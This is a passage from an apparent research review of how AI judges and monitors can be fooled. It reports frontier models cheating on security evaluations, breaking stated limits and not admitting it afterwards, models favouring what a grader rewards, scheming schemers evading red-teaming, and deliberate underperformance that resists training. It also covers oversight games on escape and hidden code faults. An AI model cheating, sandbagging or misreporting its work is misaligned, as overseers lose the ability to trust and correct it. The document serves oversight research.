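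The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, when it already behaved much as if the grader rewarded completion. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, while learning that it rewards honesty made the model keep its word. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent, whichever behavior the grader was said to reward. This makes the checkpoints harder to compare, though it can hardly explain a gap of 78 points.

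These results suggest that a capable generator may adapt to a judge it has only read about, or to one it imagines. In the Codenames experiment, a small model needed hundreds of training steps to exploit a flawed judge. The o3 copies never received a reward from the fictional grader, but they changed their behaviour after reading false documents about it. Those documents stated what the grader rewarded, however, and finding out which wrong answers a judge will accept is probably much harder.

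### Checkpoints without safety training

These checkpoints differ from the models that developers release, which normally get additional training to be honest and to follow the developer's rules. That training might well lead a model to put the developer's wishes above the grader's. Højmark and colleagues didn't measure the gap in the released version of o3, so the 87% is not direct evidence about a product that people use.

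The original gpt-oss-120b, a released model with safety training, has a 33-point gap. This is weaker evidence than the gap's growth over the o3 run because it depends on the gap's absolute size. If the documents about the grader happened to be more convincing than those about the other parties, they would inflate the gap at every checkpoint but couldn't make it grow. The growth is therefore the firmest result, although it was measured in models that nobody deploys.

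The effect of safety training on a reward-seeker is also uncertain. It could change the model's goals, or teach the model that graders reward good behaviour in situations that look like safety tests. Højmark and colleagues point to preliminary evidence for the second possibility from their earlier work, in which training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

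The evidence on recently released models is mixed. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found cases where the model reasoned about how it was being assessed and acted in ways that could undermine the assessment. In a large simulation of internal coding work, the same model drew about half as many serious misalignment flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety training evidently doesn't remove the behaviour, but nobody has published a figure for how much it reduces the grader gap.

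### Cheating in security tests

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the released and pre-release models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The models had to break into a simulated computer system, within stated limits, and find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside those limits or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. No prompt asked the models to cheat.

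All five did so in some runs. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports 475 runs per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%, or about 67 runs. AISI used a language model as a monitor to detect the cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert.

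More capable models cheated neither more nor less than weaker ones. AISI concludes that the details of training, including safety training, shape the behaviour as much as capability does. This is compatible with the growing gap in o3, because the o3 researchers followed one model through one kind of training, while AISI compared finished models from two companies.

AISI says it uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often described the action as allowed, which AISI thinks may be a real misunderstanding. Many wrote no reasoning about the action, while others considered whether it would be cheating and went ahead.

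The study doesn't establish reward-seeking either, because AISI didn't vary what the models believed about the grader. A model trying only to find the string, by any means, would cheat in much the same way as one trying to get a high score. Whatever the motive, AISI warns that successful cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify.

### Less to go on when reading a model's behaviour

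Several of these findings rely on reading what a model wrote or did. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports from AISI's pre-release tests of new models that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected in May. Clean transcripts from a new model are therefore weaker evidence than the same transcripts from an older one.

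### What good behaviour in tests can show about scheming

In behavioural red-teaming, developers search for situations in which a model behaves very badly, and hold the model back if they find signs of scheming. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that this is a useful part of a plan but probably can't give strong evidence that a model isn't scheming. The difficulty is that a schemer has good reason to behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

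How much a clean result is worth depends on d, the chance that the tests would have exposed the model if it were scheming. Suppose that a developer starts with a 10% suspicion and that a model that isn't scheming always passes. After a clean result,

chance of scheming = 0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

| Chance that the tests would expose a schemer | Chance of scheming after a clean result |
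|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Extra tests help only if they raise d, and even a thousand tests may raise it very little if the model can recognise them as tests. Nobody can measure d directly without a set of models that actually scheme.

Bad behaviour is hard to interpret too, because models that aren't scheming also misbehave. If schemers fail a test 60% of the time and other models fail it 50% of the time, a failure raises the probability that a model is scheming from 10% to only about 12%. AISI found that all five models cheated, which is a reason to expect differences this small. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers a related dispute over whether researchers read too much into alarming results. Evan Hubinger, who worked on a well-known Anthropic study of blackmail by models, replied that his team had been open that the results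 came from stress tests, not normal use.

*Scheming evals mislead in both directions* found that models behave about the same whether they believe they are in a test or in real use, and a separate paper from Google DeepMind and LASR found this as well. This is mildly reassuring, since a schemer should behave worse when it thinks nobody is checking. But the first paper also found that the quick automated measures in this field were unreliable, in ways that people noticed only when they read the transcripts.

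Tom Davidson gives the best reply to Redwood's pessimism, in a comment on a similar argument. He expects that if models scheme, evidence of it will turn up. A weak schemer might do useful work to avoid suspicion, but developers can then use that work to build better tests for the next model. If one model has spent a long time designing a test, another would have to be much more capable to cause a catastrophe on its first attempt without triggering the test.

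This seems right, within limits. A weak schemer might build a poor test on purpose, but developers can check a test more easily than they can check most research, by planting known misbehaviour and seeing whether the test finds it. However, they can't plant misbehaviour that neither they nor the weaker model has thought of. The plan also requires each new model to be only modestly more capable than the one that helped build its tests.

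Developers may not need to prove that a model isn't scheming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue the weaker claim that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. Evidence from inside the model might help, though Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such evidence alone probably wouldn't persuade a company to take costly action.

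### What to assume about a current generator

It is safest to assume that a current generator recognizes that its answers will probably be judged, and that it will to some degree give the answers it expects the judge to like. The degree depends on its training, and users usually can't determine it. These studies don't show that any released model is scheming, but they don't rule it out either, because the grader gap is the same whether a model seeks approval as an end in itself or as cover for another goal.

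A reward-seeking generator is less dangerous to a weak judge than a scheming one. If it knows the right answer, it has no reason to submit a wrong one unless it expects the judge to prefer the wrong one. Suppose it knows the answer to 80% of questions, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of the most convincing wrong answers the generator can find. If it answers correctly when it can and submits a convincing wrong answer when it can't, about 14% of accepted answers are wrong. If its wrong answers were instead ordinary mistakes, which the judge accepted 20% of the time, the figure would be about 5%. A schemer with the same abilities could also mislead the judge on questions it can answer. Doing so on one in eight of those questions would raise the figure to 22%, and doing so on all of them would make every accepted answer wrong.

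A labelled trial is also more informative about a reward-seeker, provided that it believes the same judge assesses both the trial and later use. In the o3 experiment, changing that belief alone raised the rate of broken promises from 9% to 87%, so behaviour in a trial that looks like an honesty test may be a poor guide to behaviour in work that looks like a race to finish. Other motives could also make trial results a poor guide to later behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that want to be deployed regardless of reward, and argues that pure reward-seekers are probably noticeable at first but that some of these related types pose different risks. A model that wanted deployment would have a reason to do well in a trial, but the trial wouldn't show what it would do once deployed.

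## How the capability gap changes the result, and whether the worst case can be measured

A judge's error rates hold only for the generator whose answers they were measured on, and developers keep replacing generators with more capable ones. To predict whether a judge will still work with the next generator, one needs a measure of the capability gap between the judge and that generator, and some idea of how the gap affects the judge's success.

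### Ratings for deceivers and overseers

The Elo system, best known from chess, turns a difference in ratings into an expected score. If an overseer has rating G and a deceiver has rating H,

overseer's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, 24% when it is rated 200 points lower, about 9% when it is rated 400 points lower, and 1% when it is rated 800 points lower. Each additional 400 points divides the overseer's odds of winning by ten.

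Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied this to four games in which one language model tries to deceive and another tries to stop it:

- Mafia, a party game in which five players try to identify a hidden opponent through discussion and voting
- Debate with assigned sides, in which both debaters count as deceivers
- Backdoor Code, in which the deceiver adds a hidden fault to a program and the overseer inspects the result
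- Wargames, a role-play in which one model tries to escape a company's control, another tries to prevent this, and a third narrates and decides who won

Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It also has two ratings in each game, one as deceiver and one as overseer. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating the game ratings to the general rating. They expect each line to be flat at both ends, because a model too weak to follow the rules gains nothing from a small improvement, and a model that already plays perfectly can't improve. The ratings in a simple counting game followed this pattern.

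How quickly overseers and deceivers improve as general ability rises matters more than the capability gap between them. If overseers improve faster, a task becomes easier to oversee as both sides improve together. Overseers improved faster in every game except Backdoor Code.

### Oversight in steps

A weak overseer might do better with a chain of models than by overseeing the strongest deceiver directly. It would oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then oversee a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

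Suppose that both game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, and that an overseer is rated A points above a deceiver of the same general ability. If n equal steps cover a general gap of D points, the formula used by Engels and colleagues gives

chance that all n steps succeed = (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^(−n)

For a gap of 400 points, the results are:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
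|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

Intermediate models therefore help only if the task already favours the overseer. If it doesn't, each extra step is one more chance to fail.

Engels and colleagues combined this calculation with their fitted lines to find the best number of steps for each game. The last column gives the overseer's chance of success with that number of steps.

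| Game | Deceiver's rating as general ability rises | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises | Rises more slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates. Random players almost never win the other games, so comparing success rates alone makes debate seem much safer than it is. Success generally falls further as the capability gap grows.

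### Why the ratings may not carry over

These percentages are extrapolations. The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The figures for 400 points depend on the fitted lines continuing without levelling off. Engels and colleagues also played only single steps and calculated the rest, and they note that failures at different steps may not be independent in practice.

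A game rating also depends on the rules. Mafia would have different lines if it had two hidden opponents, or fewer players looking for them. A real task has no set rules that fix the balance between the two sides, and nobody knows where a judge of research plans would fall on this scale. The general rating is also imperfect, because it partly reflects which answers people like.

The win rate in Backdoor Code corresponds to the judge's false-acceptance rate but doesn't measure its true-acceptance rate, which also matters for choosing answers. The overseer wins by flagging a faulty program and loses nothing by flagging good ones. An overseer that flagged every program would therefore never lose, even though a judge that rejected every answer would be useless for selection.

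The slopes can also be misleading. In Backdoor Code, stronger deceivers won more often mostly because they were better at programming, not at deception. More of their faults worked as intended, but the working ones escaped detection no more often than those written by weaker models.

All the deceptive models were prompted to deceive, and the newest were from early 2025. The study is better evidence that the effect of a capability gap varies by task than it is for any particular success rate.

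### Judges that keep learning

The Elo calculation treats the judge as fixed during play. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (November 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues instead trained a judge alongside the model it was judging. An agent performs a task and earns a reward for how good the outcome looks. A monitor reads everything the agent did and either reports a deception, with quoted evidence, or reports none. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's report. The monitor earns a reward for reports that pass this check, and the agent receives a penalty when the monitor exposes a deception.

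The monitor gets several updates for each update to the agent, so it can adapt to what the agent has just learned. The researchers started from agents that had already learned to deceive, and compared this method with an untrained monitor of the same design. The table gives results for an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the role-play, the agent has an aim or a past mistake that it may conceal from the user. In the search task, it can look up the answers with a forbidden tool.

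| Oversight | Deceptive replies in role-play | Use of the forbidden tool in search | Correct in search without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 30.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% |
| Trained monitor of the agent's size | 7.2% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Trained monitor, smaller than the agent | 5.6% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

The smaller monitor had 3 billion parameters, and the agent had 8 billion. On the search task, the smaller monitor caught a smaller share of the deception during training than the larger one did. It also usually needed more updates, especially on a third task, online shopping. Deception still ended about as low as it did with the larger monitor. The smaller monitor's apparent lead in the role-play figures is not evidence that it did better, because the two figures have reported spreads of 13 to 18 points.

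A simple calculation suggests why it may not matter if a monitor catches fewer cases. Suppose the forbidden tool raises the agent's average reward from 0.4 to 1, and the penalty for getting caught is 1. Using the tool then adds 0.6 to the agent's average reward, but also brings an average penalty equal to the monitor's catch rate. Once the monitor catches more than 60% of cases, the penalty outweighs the gain, so monitors that catch 70% and 95% both push the agent towards honesty.

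#### What adaptation adds

A generator that trains against a fixed judge can keep exploiting any mistake it finds. Li and colleagues saw this with another fixed monitor, where deception first declined and then rose sharply. An adapting judge trains on the same new answers as the generator, so a trick that works at first may stop working once it becomes common.

This protection depends on the deception becoming common. An agent that deceives once in 10,000 tasks gives the monitor almost nothing to learn from and incurs almost no penalty. The judge also stops adapting when developers freeze it for use, so a generator they update later would again face a judge with a fixed set of mistakes.

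The monitor also had help from a verifier, a fixed Qwen3-8B as large as the agent, so the experiment shows that a weak monitor can work when a stronger model checks its reports. Because the verifier is fixed, its mistakes don't adapt. Li and colleagues prove that the agent and monitor are both honest at equilibrium if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's average score for any given report is off by at most half the reward for a correct exposure. They measured an error of 18% of that reward, well within the limit, but they calculated it from how often the verifier wrongly rejected reports on average. The theorem requires the limit to hold for the worst possible transcript and report.

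### People as judges

Human judges don't receive updates in this way, and some recent evidence suggests that AI systems have become unusually good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again.

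The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than coached debaters. Limiting how much a generator may write in its own defence may therefore be a simple precaution for human judges. Nobody has shown that the limit makes verdicts more accurate, though, and a short answer may leave out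 evidence that the judge needs.

Measuring persuasion gives only indirect evidence about how well people judge answers. A policy proposal has no agreed correct answer, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. The participants weren't looking for errors, weren't rewarded for finding them, and didn't hear from an opponent. A persuasive generator might also raise the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by the same factor, which would leave selection about as useful as before.

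Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. People reading quickly about unfamiliar subjects evidently can't be relied on to notice false claims unaided, but the experiment doesn't show how specialists with time to check would do.

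Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop would be little help to a judge, who has to give a verdict soon after reading the answer.

### Building the worst generator the judge would approve

None of these studies measures the worst-case false-acceptance rate, because they test only the deceivers that happened to be available. Researchers at Redwood Research have proposed searching for the worst case directly. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, trains a generator to do as much damage as it can while getting the judge's approval. If the red team can't produce anything seriously bad that passes, that is evidence the judge is good enough for this model and this use.

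The red team needs some way to know which answers are bad that doesn't depend on the judge. The proposal describes several:

- Experts check the answers far more carefully than anyone could in routine use.
- The red team changes the task so that a bad result is easy to detect afterwards, while the difficult part of getting it past the judge stays the same.
- The test moves to a field that experts understand well, and the judge gets only the information it would have in actual use. For forecasts, this can mean using past events and hiding what happened next.
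- Two copies of the generator learn to give contradictory answers that both pass. At least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

The last method can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, since a judge might consistently favour the same wrong answer.

If the red team has a source of true scores, it can train the generator on a weighted difference like the one Roger used to pick solutions, which rewards a high score from the judge and penalizes true quality. It trains generators at several weights and plots the judge's score against true quality. It then picks the generator with the lowest true quality among those whose judge's scores fall within the normal range. The judge can't reliably rule that generator out. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* runs a small version of this test in a Codenames game, using judges with hand-written flaws.

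The usual alternative to red-teaming is to train a generator on the judge's scores and have experts check how good its answers are. This measures the damage from ordinary optimisation, whereas the red team looks for bad answers the judge would accept if the generator misbehaved.

Under the proposal, developers would run the test on the exact model and task they plan to use, and repeat it for each new model or task instead of extrapolating from weaker models. Testing gets harder when the judge relies on other models for help, because those models might collude with the generator. The red team would then have to attack the whole system at once, and the proposers found a counterexample to every formal version of that test they tried.

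### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the red team submits 300 wrong answers and the judge rejects them all. If the judge's false-acceptance rate on such answers is r, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^300. At r = 1%, that is just under 5%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore produce this result less than one time in 20, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

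| Wrong answers, all rejected | Upper limit on the false-acceptance rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single false acceptance in 300 raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

A judge that accepts 1% of wrong answers may still accept too many, since allowing 20 draws per question could raise the chance of accepting at least one to about 18%. Even without redraws, the judge would accept about 100 wrong answers if it saw one for each of 10,000 questions.

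The limit also applies only to answers from the source used in the trial, so it is not a limit on the worst-case rate. Testing the judge on 300 ordinary mistakes gives a limit only on how often it accepts ordinary mistakes, and testing it on 300 answers from one red team's generator gives a limit only on that generator's success rate.

Even 300 answers can be weaker evidence than they appear, because training often makes a generator repeat whatever works best, so the answers may be variations on one idea. Evidence about the worst case depends on how many different attacks the judge has faced. If ten red teams train generators independently and all ten fail, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of such teams would succeed, however many answers each team submitted.

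### When the red team is weaker than the generator

An attack can fail because the system is robust or because the attack is too weak to find a flaw, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) pointed out for image classifiers. The paper proposes testing the attack on a modified problem where a successful attack is known to exist. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the original problem is only weak evidence that the system is robust.

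Developers could do the same with a judge by giving a copy of it a known blind spot and checking whether the red team finds it. As with planted misbehaviour, success would be weaker evidence that the team could find subtler flaws that only a stronger generator could use.

The Elo formula gives a rough idea of how much a difference in strength could matter. Suppose the judge accepts 1% of the red team's wrong answers, and the real generator has a higher rating as a deceiver than the red team on the same task.

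| Generator's lead over the red team | Predicted false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 200 points | 3.1% |
| 400 points | 9.2% |
| 800 points | 50.3% |

The table's ratings are for the specific task, so it doesn't mean that every rise in general ability makes matters worse. In Debate and Wargames, the deceiver's rating hardly changed as general ability rose. On a task like Mafia, where the deceiver's rating did rise, a clean result from a weaker red team would be much less reassuring.

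Like the trained Codenames model, a red team can also learn from many of the judge's verdicts and from true scores, which a real schemer may not have. A test by an equally capable red team may therefore overstate what the generator would achieve in use, which is safer than understating it.

### When the red team holds back

The obvious way to get a red team as capable as the generator is to train a copy of the generator. But if the generator is scheming, the copy may avoid exploiting the judge's weaknesses during the test so that developers don't fix them.

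Training might overcome this reluctance, because it rewards every successful attack and makes similar ones more likely. But it can reward only what the model tries. If a model would attempt a certain attack once in a million answers, and training samples 100,000 answers, the attack has about a 90% chance of never appearing. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) tested whether a model can resist training by deliberately avoiding the behaviour that would be rewarded. The researchers made reasoning models that underperformed on purpose, and these models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities. This shows that holding back can work, but not that ordinary models do it, because the researchers had built the behaviour in.

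Redwood's researchers took the problem seriously but doubted that it would defeat the whole approach. They expected training to bring out a model's abilities in most important settings, except where success is so rare that there is almost nothing to reward. *Exploration Hacking* is a reason to be less confident in that expectation, at least for a model that already has a strategy for resisting training.

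A red team that might be holding back is still worth using because any weakness it finds is real, although a failure to find one is hard to interpret. Planting a blind spot helps less here than it does with a weak red team, since a scheming red team could report the planted blind spot and keep quiet about a real one.

Developers could also use a trusted model as the red team, but it will usually be weaker than the generator. So they could train trusted red teams of several sizes, measure how the judge's false-acceptance rate changes with red-team size, and extrapolate to the generator. A flat rate would be more reassuring than a rising one. This estimate doesn't need the generator's cooperation, but it relies on extrapolating from weaker models, which Redwood's test was designed to avoid.
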